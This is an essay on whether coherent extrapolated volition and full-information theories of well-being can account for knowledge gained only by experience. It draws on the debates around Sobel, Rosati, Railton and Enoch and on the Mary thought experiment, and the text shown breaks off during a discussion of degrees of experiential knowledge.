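# Can coherent extrapolated volition and other idealised-reflection targets capture what people learn only by experience?

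## What are idealised-reflection targets, and why might experience be a problem for them?

An AI system with an idealised-reflection target aims to do what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected well. The best-known such target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2004 for an AI far more capable than any human. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have defended similarly structured theories of well-being, on which what is good for a person is what that person would want if fully informed. In the 1990s, several philosophers objected that nobody could be fully informed in the relevant way, because part of what one needs to know to choose between two lives comes only from living them, and nobody can live both and remain the person whose life is in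 question. If this objection holds for theories of well-being, it may also hold for CEV.

### Why idealised wishes and not present ones

Suppose a thirsty person mistakes a glass of bleach for water and asks a household robot to pass it. A robot that served the wish as it stands would pass the bleach. Better prediction of human behaviour would not help, because an accurate model of this person's decisions would correctly forecast that they will drink from the glass. It would help to separate what the person values, a drink of water, from what they believe, that the glass contains water. The robot could then keep the value, correct the belief, and work out what the person would choose, which is a glass of water from the tap.

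Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B. Extrapolating a volition means working it out from knowledge of the person, which for an advanced AI might include a complete readout of their brain.

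Changes in people's wishes over time are harder to deal with than mistakes of fact. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if a system serves people's current wishes, they may later regret what they asked for, and may come to approve of things that felt burdensome at the time. *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), adds that training a model on people's rankings of its answers, as AI developers now do, may not capture any fuller notion of a flourishing life.

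Yudkowsky objects to having programmers write down a list of good principles instead of referring to people's wishes, because any such list would be too short. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a system that carried over only ten of them would violate the rest, for instance by keeping people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The list would also make the moral outlook of whoever wrote it permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. An aim that refers to what people would come to want allows for the possibility that their current values are wrong.

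### The wording of CEV

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "in poetic terms" as what humankind would wish if we "knew more, thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The wish counts only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where different people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The definition also requires that the extrapolation and interpretation be done as we would wish.

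Knowing more means, for example, that Fred learns which box holds the diamond. Thinking faster covers what a person would conclude with more time or brainpower. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. The phrase about the people we wish we were deals with conflict inside one person. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and that Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred, as he hopes one day to be, would be horrified at the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition. Growing up together means that the extrapolation should include people's influence on one another, because they do not form their views alone.

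In Arbital's plainer version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control or more power to change themselves. The AI acts on these wishes only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to become raw material for paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping, however long they reflected. The AI should then protect people from the paperclip-maker and let them choose their own toppings. Arbital proposes CEV for a later advanced AI, not the first one built, and only when its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated aim.

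In the 2004 document, agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as on how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require more agreement before steering towards something than before preventing something, and to grow more cautious as the extrapolated selves moved further from the real ones. By the end of the same document he had demoted these rules to possible additions. He calls the gap between the real and extrapolated selves distance. It is short if the present person would readily accept the extrapolated wish once it was explained, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Someone who had lived through many different lives would presumably be a long distance from the person who began.

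### One person's wishes and humanity's

CEV concerns humankind as a whole, while personal CEV is the extrapolated wishes of one individual. CEV depends on personal CEV because Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many individual extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it. An obstacle to extrapolating one person's wishes may therefore be an obstacle to extrapolating everyone's.

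The problem need not be fatal. If an AI misjudged whether a particular person would be better off as a farmer or as a pilot, humanity's agreement about paperclips would survive. But some of the questions that a CEV might settle affect everyone at once and involve lives that nobody has lived. Yudkowsky suggests that a CEV could choose a small set of background rules for the world, and his example of a current rule is that people age, weaken and die. Whether people would want to abolish that rule depends partly on what several centuries of life without it would be like, which no one can describe from experience.

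### Defining the good and finding it out

A full-information theory holds that what a person would want if fully informed determines what is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who have endorsed or elaborated such accounts. In some versions, a person's good depends on what an ideal adviser, an informed and rational version of that person, would want for the actual person. These theories appeal partly because they connect a person's good with that person's own motives. Loeb (1995) remarks in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that if the two had nothing to do with each other, it would be hard to see why anyone should take an interest in their own good.

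According to Sobel, these theories hold that informed desires make it true that something is good for someone, rather than tracking an independent truth. He reports an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Enoch uses the analogy to ask why people who think that desires create value should idealise those desires, and Sobel answers him. The distinction matters for CEV because a procedure for finding out what is good can make small errors and still be useful. A definition of the good is held to a stricter standard. It makes its own answers correct, so it fails if even one answer is plainly wrong or if it gives no answer where there ought to be one.

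*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the normative problem of deciding what the target should be and the epistemic problem of determining what people actually want and what an action will lead to.

Yudkowsky's own description gives good support for treating CEV as a procedure. He calls it an initial dynamic, a first process whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". If people would prefer some other arrangement, the process should find that out and replace itself. The distinction between a procedure and a definition matters because the objection from experience may show only that some comparisons between lives are out of reach. When Gwern set out the objection for an online forum in *Against utilitarianism*, one reader replied that he could perfectly well judge a day spent with a good book to be better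 than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Such easy comparisons don't defend a definition, which has to handle the hard ones too, but they may partly defend a procedure if it relies mostly on easy ones.

The procedural reading does not settle everything, though, because Arbital pairs CEV with a theory that "right", for a given speaker, means what that speaker would want after extrapolation. Anyone who accepts the theory along with the procedure has to defend that definition. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a paper from 2026, argues that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so that even its standard of correctness is what humanity would want. The paper adds that we can check a system's accuracy against the outside world today, but we cannot check the output of a CEV.

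### What a first taste teaches

Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. If this person read everything that can be written about pineapple, from its chemistry to the testimony of people who love it, they would learn that they would probably like it, but it seems they still wouldn't know how it tastes until they tried it. By tasting it, they would gain experiential knowledge, which is knowledge of what a state or a life is like that people usually gain by undergoing it. This knowledge is relevant to their choice because the taste is the main reason for wanting pineapple.

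The standard examples of extrapolation don't involve knowledge that comes only from experience. One sentence can correct someone who is wrong about what is in the glass or which box holds the diamond. Arbital describes the relevant increase in knowledge as more knowledge of "declarative facts and expected outcomes", which sentences can convey. Someone deciding whether to eat pineapple may do just as well with a reliable forecast ("you will like it") as with a taste. It is less clear that a forecast would be enough for someone choosing between becoming a monk and raising a family, when each life would change what they care about.

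### The argument from experience

Most of the objection comes from two papers. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable". Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts both that a fully informed adviser is possible and that the adviser's wishes would have authority over the person advised. In outline, their combined argument is as follows.

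1. There are facts bearing on how good a life is for someone that one can know only by experience.
2. The idealised standpoint must contain those facts.
3. No single standpoint can contain them all and still speak for the person.
4. So what that standpoint wants does not fix what is good for the person.

The argument rules out both partial and full information. An idealised version of a person who lacks some of the facts may want something as misguided as the bleach, while one who has all the facts no longer represents the person, so their wishes have no more authority than a stranger's.

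Premise 3 is the least obvious. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that someone comparing licorice and peach ice cream has the same tastes throughout, whereas someone comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. Fully appreciating each life normally takes a particular sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

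Some critics of the argument deny premise 1 because they think a new experience teaches no new fact. Lycan believes this is the mainstream response to a thought experiment about Mary, a colour scientist who has seen only black and white until the day she sees red. Others deny premise 2. Norlin suggests that a theory could instead require all the information the person is capable of having, which may be much less than all there is. Murphy (1999) also argues against the demand for full information.

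Premise 3 claims that one mind could not take in such different points of view, and that the changes it would go through would deprive it of its authority. Beaulieu (1997) rejects both claims in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Sarch (2010) attacks internalism about a person's good, which Rosati relies on to argue for the loss of authority. Internalism is the view that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it.

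A defender of CEV can also accept the whole argument but deny that it seriously undermines CEV. The argument's conclusion is about what determines a person's good, and a procedure can guide decisions without determining that. Gwern comes close to this defence when he traces the objection to the assumption that the judge of lives must never err. Without that assumption, a judge with incomplete information is acceptable. A procedure also doesn't need a single standpoint. In the parliamentary model, several extrapolated versions of one person vote and bargain over what to recommend. These defences work only if the defender separates CEV from the theory of rightness that Arbital attaches to it, and can say how large an error the procedure could make before it stopped being a good guide.

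## Why must an ideal adviser know what lives are like?

The second premise of the argument from experience is that the idealised standpoint must contain what people can learn only by experience. Versions of this requirement appear throughout the tradition from John Stuart Mill onwards, so it did not originate with the critics of full-information theories. The philosophers who held these versions disagreed about what an informed person has to know, and most did not explain how the person would come to know it.

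### From Mill's judges to Lewis's imagination

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that the way to rank two of them is to ask people who have experienced both. Sobel treats this test of competent judges as an inspiration for full-information theories. He states its root idea more generally, as the claim that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option does more for their well-being, whatever else is true of it. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with the sensation of pleasure, but Mill's test relies on the judges' preferences instead.

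Acquaintance here means first-hand experience. It is easy to get for two pleasures that one person can have in the same week. But no human has first-hand experience of being a pig, and Mill also claimed that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, on the grounds that the human knows both sides of the comparison.

Henry Sidgwick asked for foresight instead. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he set out a definition of a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately realised those consequences in imagination. In a nearby passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick supposes that the person has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the desired thing would be like. Someone hoping for a promotion might have an accurate intellectual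 forecast of the salary, hours and travel, but an emotional forecast that misses how lonely they will feel on the fourth trip of the month. Sidgwick requires both forecasts to be accurate, but he doesn't require the person to have held the job.

John Rawls drew on Sidgwick in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied the idea to whole plans of life. On his account, a person's good depends on the plan they would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and having reviewed "what it would be like" to carry out each plan. This requires much more than knowing two pleasures, because a plan may run for fifty years and include raising children or joining a religious order, and the person has to anticipate all of it.

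Richard Brandt's requirement is more modest. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing desires by cognitive psychotherapy, the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information", as he puts it in a passage Murphy quotes. The person repeatedly brings the facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at times when the facts could affect the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it. Suppose someone has avoided dogs since one bit them in childhood. If they kept reminding themselves how rarely dogs bite and the aversion faded, it was irrational in Brandt's sense.

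Brandt's facts could be printed in a textbook. Their vividness is how forcefully they come to mind, and Brandt doesn't require the person to have had the experiences that the facts are about. Rosati adds that Brandt asks only for currently available information, so his theory has the structure of a full-information theory but isn't quite one. She regards the move to full information as a natural response to fairly obvious objections. For example, a smoker in 1900 could have gone over every established fact about tobacco and still wanted cigarettes, because nobody had yet established that smoking causes lung cancer.

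Peter Railton removed that limit in *Moral Realism* (1986). He starts with an actual individual, A, and adds unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about A's body, psychology, circumstances and history and the laws that govern them. The resulting person, A+, also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition. Elsewhere Railton describes the adviser's standpoint as "fully and vividly informed".

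In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves milk. His ideal adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would upset his stomach further, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids, so some of his knowledge is about what things would be like for Lonnie. He gets this knowledge from a complete science of Lonnie and a perfect imagination, and Railton never has him drink the fluids himself.

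David Lewis required less information than Railton but put even more weight on imagination. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper that first appeared in 1989, defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. As Sobel points out, Lewis's idealised person needs completely accurate powers of imagination but does not need to believe every truth. To judge a quiet life in the country, they would have to imagine that life thoroughly and correctly, and they could do so without knowing the history of the local drainage board. (Lewis also held, in his work on the mind, that what a new experience gives people is an ability and not a piece of information.)

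The reason these definitions come to require experience is easiest to follow in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), which builds a full-information theory by fixing one problem at a time. If a person's good is whatever they desire, then a strong drug is good for someone who wants it and doesn't know its long-term effects. Requiring the person to be informed about the drug fixes this. Many philosophers think the person must also know about the alternatives and be able to understand all this information. Shemmer argues that this still isn't enough for choosing between two films, because the person needs to know how each film would affect them, and only someone who experiences the films could know that. The repaired theory therefore requires the informed person to have experienced every life available to them.

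Shemmer's remark about films is too strong if it is about predicting our reactions, since someone who has enjoyed six films by the same director can often guess how they will feel about the seventh. The remark is more plausible if it means that the guess leaves out the film's effect itself. The repaired theory is only as well supported as the claim that this omission matters to the choice.

### Wanting something for a less informed self

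What a fully informed version of a person would want for herself can be useless as advice to the actual person. Suppose a woman wants to go to the cinema this evening but doesn't know when the film starts. Looking up the times would be good for her. Her fully informed version already knows them, so she has no desire to look them up. If the woman's good consisted in what her informed version would want for herself, looking up the times would not be good for the woman.

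The remedy is to ask what the informed version would want the uninformed woman to want. Shemmer calls this the advice model. Railton likewise asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want A to want, not what A+ wants for himself. His reason is that A+ presumably wants no more information, because he knows there is none to be had, but might well want more if he were in A's place.

The adviser must take the same step when he has had experiences that the actual person has not. In one of Shemmer's examples, the fully informed version of an uneducated labourer has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed version's desire to work on hard problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well. Another adviser has tasted many good wines and wants a fancy bottle for himself, but he knows that his actual self, whose palate is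 less developed, would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. He needs to know both how the wine tastes to someone with his training and how it would taste to someone without it. Drinking more wine teaches him the first but may make the second harder to recover.

Shemmer also objects that an adviser has to adjust his own desires to fit someone else's situation, and the advice model gives no standard for doing so. An adviser who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just have a perverse wish to see that self suffer. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would be circular, because a benevolent person aims at another's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer suggests that the adviser's wishes must be reasonable, and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see the justification for them.

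Railton's wording fills part of the gap, because A+ considers what he would want to want if he were in A's position. He imagines living with the result himself, so ordinary self-concern can partly replace benevolence. But this assumes that A+ can put his present desires aside while he imagines it, and Railton concedes that this may be psychologically impossible. He compares the problem to measurement in science, since giving someone enough information to find out their real interests may disturb their psychology and change the interests one meant to observe. He thinks this calls for caution in attributing interests to people and for a theory of how large the disturbance is, but does not by itself justify scepticism.

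### Why idealise at all?

All of these theories give informed desires more authority than people's actual desires. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the source of the watch analogy, Enoch asks what justifies this. He presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good for a person. A theory based on actual desires has a natural motivation but gives hopeless answers, such as that it is good for the thirsty person to drink the bleach. Appealing to informed desires improves the answers, but then the theorist seems to be using desires to detect a good that was already there.

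Sobel also discusses Enoch's objections to other justifications for idealising. Enoch argues that a theory needs more in its favour than better answers, because one could construct many different theories that give the right answers. Lewis had appealed to the fact that people ordinarily try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that they do this because they implicitly believe, rightly or wrongly, that imagination helps them detect values that don't depend on their desires. He concedes that a theorist who openly proposes to revise the everyday notion of value is in a better position to idealise. This concession applies widely, since Sobel observes that many prominent defenders of these theories, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered them as revisions of this kind.

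Sobel's main reply is that Enoch has missed the obvious reason for idealising, which is that information and experience give the person a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. In another of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. She wants the marriage she falsely imagines, so in one sense she does not want the one she would get. Similarly, if someone who has never tasted pineapple is indifferent to it, their indifference is not a response to the taste, and it does not show that eating pineapple would do them no good.

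Sobel illustrates the point with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have the person clean their palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. The test can be double-blind, and the tester needs no view about which flavour ought to win. These precautions make sense because there is a fact about what each flavour is like to eat, and they don't presuppose a further fact, independent of the person's response, about which flavour is their favourite.

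This is a good answer to the watch analogy. Enoch is right that improving an instrument requires something for it to get right, but in Sobel's account, that is what the option is like. The option's value can still depend on the desire the person forms once they understand it accurately. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to produce answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose a fully informed person as the standard, because critics regularly complain that nobody can work out what such a person would want.

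Enoch also argues that actual desires connect a person's good with the person as they are, and that informed desires lose this connection. Sobel doesn't find informed desires so alien. Visitors who ask locals which restaurants are good don't feel that the resulting desires belong to someone else. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it already suits them. Actual desires include some that the person disowns, so giving all of them authority would not keep people close to their own good either.

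The ice-cream case proves less than it seems to, because the taster presumably wanted a flavour they would enjoy all along, and tasting may only tell them which flavour that is. Sobel discusses this interpretation and a related view of Donald Hubin's, on which disappointment with a thing is a sign that the person never wanted it for its own sake. A theory like Hubin's can give information an important role without giving any authority to desires that the person doesn't yet have. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot rely on this view, because Enoch thinks that singling out what people want for its own sake needs the same kind of defence as idealising does. This is a fair objection to Enoch, but it doesn't refute Hubin's view. Hubin's view is harder to apply to a choice between becoming a monk and raising a family, where there may be no settled aim, like enjoying a dessert, for the information to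 serve.

Someone could also ask why accuracy should give a desire the power to make things good. Sobel answers that if a person's good depends on what they want, the theory must distinguish wanting a thing from only seeming to want it, and a desire that survives accurate information is more truly a desire for its object. This should satisfy people who already believe that desires determine a person's good, and Sobel doesn't claim to persuade anyone else. Enoch was not satisfied, and in his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returns to the observation that philosophers who reduce value to our responses rarely let all of our actual responses count.

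Railton's own account is hard to place in this debate. He holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's constitution, tastes and circumstances, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wish. He compares a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and assigns a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physicist gives that figure because the objective chance is one in five, and the chance would be the same if there were no physicist. On this picture A+ is like a watch in good repair, so Enoch's objection to idealising loses its force. But Railton still identifies the relevant facts as the ones that would lead an informed Lonnie to want the fluids, and he needs a reason for using an informed wish to identify them, which Sobel's rationale would provide.

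Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Sobel's rationale supports giving an ideal adviser an accurate view of the options, but philosophers build in other improvements too. The rationale therefore covers the part of CEV in which people know more, but gives no obvious support to the part in which they are more the people they wished they were. A defender of CEV would have to justify that second part in some other way.

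### An adviser who does not know what the options are like

Sobel justifies idealising as a way to give someone a perfect forecast of each option, and he acknowledges that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide one. An adviser who must recommend either the monastery or the family might know the hours of prayer, the divorce rate, the cost of schooling and how satisfied people in each life report being, but not what either life is like to live. Their preference would then rest on how they imagined each life. The adviser is therefore open to the same complaint as the woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart, despite having better statistics than she had.

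The statistics are still useful. An adviser who knows that the marriage would fail has a more accurate view of it than the woman does, even if the adviser has never been married. Lacking experiential knowledge matters little when the question is whether Lonnie should drink milk, or whether someone should leave money to a grandchild in their will. It matters most when the main reason for choosing or avoiding a life is what living it would be like.

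Sobel says that he, Rosati, Loeb and David Velleman all assumed, in their papers criticising full-information theories, that idealising was meant to provide this forecast. The best reply to Enoch therefore makes the argument from experience harder to answer, because it explains why an adviser without experiential knowledge would be a poor guide. Yet fifteen years after calling the full-information approach unworkable, Sobel described informed-desire accounts as the most plausible available, without answering his earlier objections to them.

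A defender might want a reason to idealise that doesn't involve a forecast. Sobel sketches one in the spirit of David Hume. Desires cannot be true or false, but reason can discover what is true, so reason has influenced our desires as far as it can when we form them with complete and accurate factual information. An adviser of this kind needs true beliefs, which a large enough library could perhaps supply. Sobel sets the proposal aside because it does not seem to be what defenders of idealising had in mind. Lewis did not ask for every truth, and Bernard Williams, in his work on reasons for action, asked only that people avoid false beliefs. In any case, if some facts can be known only by having an experience, an adviser with complete information must know them too, so the proposal would still require experience.

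Most of the tradition also allows a less drastic response, which is to agree that an adviser must know what lives are like but deny that the adviser must live them. Mill wanted judges who had experienced both of the things they compared. Sidgwick, Rawls, Railton and Lewis wanted an accurate idea of what an option would be like, but did not require the person to get it by living through the option. This response assumes that a good enough imagination, working from good enough information, could arrive at the same knowledge.

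## Is there knowledge that only experience can give?

Premise 1 claims that people can learn some facts about how good a life is only by experience. If so, no amount of reading would make an adviser fully informed, and the adviser's imagination might have too little to work from. Philosophers of mind have debated a narrower version of this claim, about colours and tastes rather than whole lives, for more than forty years. They mostly wanted to know whether the mind is physical, but their answers also suggest what an adviser who had read everything might still be missing.

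### Mary and the bat

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, imagines a brilliant scientist called Mary who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor. She specialises in vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, such as which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how the brain then produces the words "the sky is blue". Jackson thinks she obviously learns something when she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that there is more to know than the physical facts, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

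According to *Qualia*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physical information in this argument includes the anatomy of the eye, the causes and effects of colour vision, and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as one can state them without words for what an experience is like. Herbert Feigl had described a similarly well-informed Martian in 1958. It can predict everything that people will do and say at an armistice ceremony, but it feels no compassion or piety, so it cannot imagine or share what they feel.

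Thomas Nagel's 1974 example is a bat, which perceives its surroundings by sonar. *What Imagination Teaches* (Kind 2018) quotes a passage in which Nagel tries to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in his mouth at dusk, and hanging upside down in an attic all day. He learns only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, when he wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Someone thinking of becoming a monk can make the same mistake by picturing themselves, with their present tastes, getting up at four in the morning to pray. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

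A few philosophers deny that Mary learns anything. Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland think that someone who really knew every physical fact could work out what red looks like without leaving the room. Daniel Stoljar, more cautiously, points out that because we lack Mary's knowledge, we are badly placed to say what she could deduce from it. His caution also applies to an ideal adviser, who would know far more than we do. Still, Kind observes that even most opponents of Jackson's argument accept that Mary could not know what red is like before seeing it. In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 82% of respondents agreed, so the intuition isn't peculiar to philosophers, though it could still be wrong.

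### What does Mary gain?

*Knowing What It Is Like*, a short book on this kind of knowledge, examines two plausible ideas that are in tension. One is that a person must have had an experience to know what it is like. The other is that knowing what it is like requires knowing an answer to the question "what is it like?". People can normally tell each other the answers to questions, so it is puzzling that nobody can tell Mary this one.

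We can see what the proposed solutions would mean for idealised reflection by imagining an adviser who knows everything that anyone could write down about every life open to the person she advises. She reasons without mistakes, but she has not had the experiences herself.

Jackson originally held that Mary learns a new fact, which no physical description contains. If he was right, the well-read adviser is not fully informed, because she lacks facts about what the options are like. Those facts could easily change what she wants, as a first taste of pineapple might. Jackson later gave up this view, as the title of The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* indicates. If premise 1 needed a non-physical fact, it would depend on a position that its best-known defender abandoned.

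Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed instead that Mary gains abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) points out that lessons can't teach someone what Vegemite, a yeast spread, tastes like if they have never tried it. But he argues that knowing what it is like "isn't the elimination of any hitherto open possibilities", so it isn't information. In his view, it consists of abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by imagining. For example, someone who knows the taste can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

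In the postscript, Lewis compares people to a device that combines a data bank with a pattern recogniser. The data bank stores the information it receives and can reason about that information. The recogniser makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses it to identify the pattern later. The device cannot turn a stored description into a template for a pattern it has never encountered. If it has a full description but no template, it lacks an ability rather than information, or at most it lacks information "in usable form".

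The well-read adviser would be in the same position. She would have a complete description of life in a monastery, but she could not imagine what that life is like and see how she reacted. People often form preferences this way, so lacking the ability might change what she wants. She would also lack the imaginative acquaintance that Lewis's own theory of value requires, even though Lewis would say she has all the information.

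Critics doubt that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities. Earl Conee describes Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she learns that it is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that people must know what an experience is like before they can gain the abilities. Martha's case also suggests that an adviser with some experience might not need all of it, because she can imagine a colour she has never seen from two that she has.

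Conee himself proposes that Mary becomes acquainted with red. He defines acquaintance as familiarity with something in the most direct way possible, and the most direct way to apprehend a quality is to experience it. Mary already knew every fact about the quality, including when other people's experiences have it. On this account, the well-read adviser would know all about the taste of pineapple without having tasted it. Whether that affects her preferences depends on what people respond to when they want something for its own sake. If they like pineapple for the taste itself, and not for facts about the taste, the adviser has not yet encountered what she would like or dislike.

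However, acquaintance alone would not be enough. Conee also describes someone who cannot imagine colours but knows what green is like while staring at something green. An adviser who similarly could not imagine past experiences would know what each life was like only while living it, and so could not compare two lives afterwards.

Many physicalists, including Brian Loar, think that Mary learns an old fact under a new phenomenal concept, which is a concept for thinking about what an experience is like. For Loar, having the phenomenal concept of blue means being able to recognise experiences of blue while having them. The concept refers to a physical property that Mary already knew about under a scientific description. Similarly, Lois Lane might know that Superman can fly and only later learn that Clark Kent can. This is the same fact about the same man, but she comes to know it in a second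 way.

Knowing a fact in a second way can change what someone does. The encyclopedia describes John, who knows that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he himself is John. If he also knows that John's train leaves in five minutes, he won't start running until he realises that he is John. Likewise, the well-read adviser may know that long isolation produces a certain brain state, and that people call this state loneliness, without thinking of it in the way that makes people want to avoid it.

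Derek Ball and Michael Tye object that Mary could have the concept before leaving the room, because people can borrow a concept from their community even if they know little about what it refers to. Torin Alter replies that she would not have mastered it. The adviser could borrow the concept of loneliness too, but that seems unlikely to help her judge how bad loneliness is.

The ability and concept accounts are more similar than they seem. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks almost everyone has misread Lewis as denying that Mary gains any factual knowledge. Lewis denied that she gains "information", which he used to mean what rules out possibilities, and learning an old fact under a new concept doesn't rule out any more of them.

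| What Mary gains | What the well-read adviser lacks | How this could affect what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Facts about what the options are like | She forms her preferences on incomplete information |
| Abilities to imagine, remember and recognise | The means to imagine an option and see how she reacts | She cannot form a preference by imagining the option accurately |
| Acquaintance with a quality | Direct familiarity with what an option is like | She may be indifferent to something that she would want for its own sake if she had met it |
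| A new concept of an old fact | A way of thinking about the fact in terms of how it feels | She may know the fact without its moving her as it would if she thought of it that way |

### The adviser's problem if physicalism is true

Only the new-fact account conflicts with physicalism. The other accounts let a physicalist answer Jackson, but each still leaves the well-read adviser without something she might need. Whether that something is a fact matters a great deal to the debate about the mind, but much less to the debate about well-being. Premise 1 can therefore be the broader claim that people can get some of what they need to judge a life only by experience. Premise 2 then requires the idealised standpoint to contain the relevant abilities, acquaintance or concepts, whichever account is right.

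An adviser who lacks only an ability or a concept still knows every fact, so she satisfies a full-information theory if "information" is taken literally. But a defender who takes it literally gives up Sobel's reason for idealising, because someone who has no idea how an option would feel is responding only to a description of it.

A better reply is that the adviser's books could contain the verdict. They could record whether a particular person would prefer pineapples or peaches after tasting both. The adviser could then recommend the right fruit without knowing how either tastes, much as a waiter who is allergic to shellfish can tell a regular customer which lobster dish they will like. However, the standard for what is good would then be the preference of someone who has tasted both fruits, not the adviser's own. A definition of a person's good would still need that experienced person to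 be possible, although a procedure could do without one if it had another way to make reliable predictions.

Some choices also depend very little on what the options would be like to live through. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and the paper argues that this gives her good reason to go, whatever the experience is like. A well-read adviser who knew Julia's commitments and the hospital's needs could reach the same conclusion. The adviser would be less useful if Julia's commitments favoured neither option and Julia wanted to know which life she would find better to live.

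### Knowing roughly what something is like

Lee (2023), in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, whereas discussions of Mary usually assume that a person either has it or doesn't. Lee thinks that Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, had some knowledge of what it was like, though most philosophers would say he had none.

In one of Lee's cases, Ms. Scarlet has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room when her captors begin letting her out for five minutes a day. She spends that time with 100 labelled colour chips, each a different shade of red, and then takes a test with unlabelled chips. At first she sometimes confuses scarlet with vermilion or crimson, but after 100 days she is highly reliable. On Lee's account, she at first knows only approximately what it is like to see scarlet, and by the end she knows exactly.

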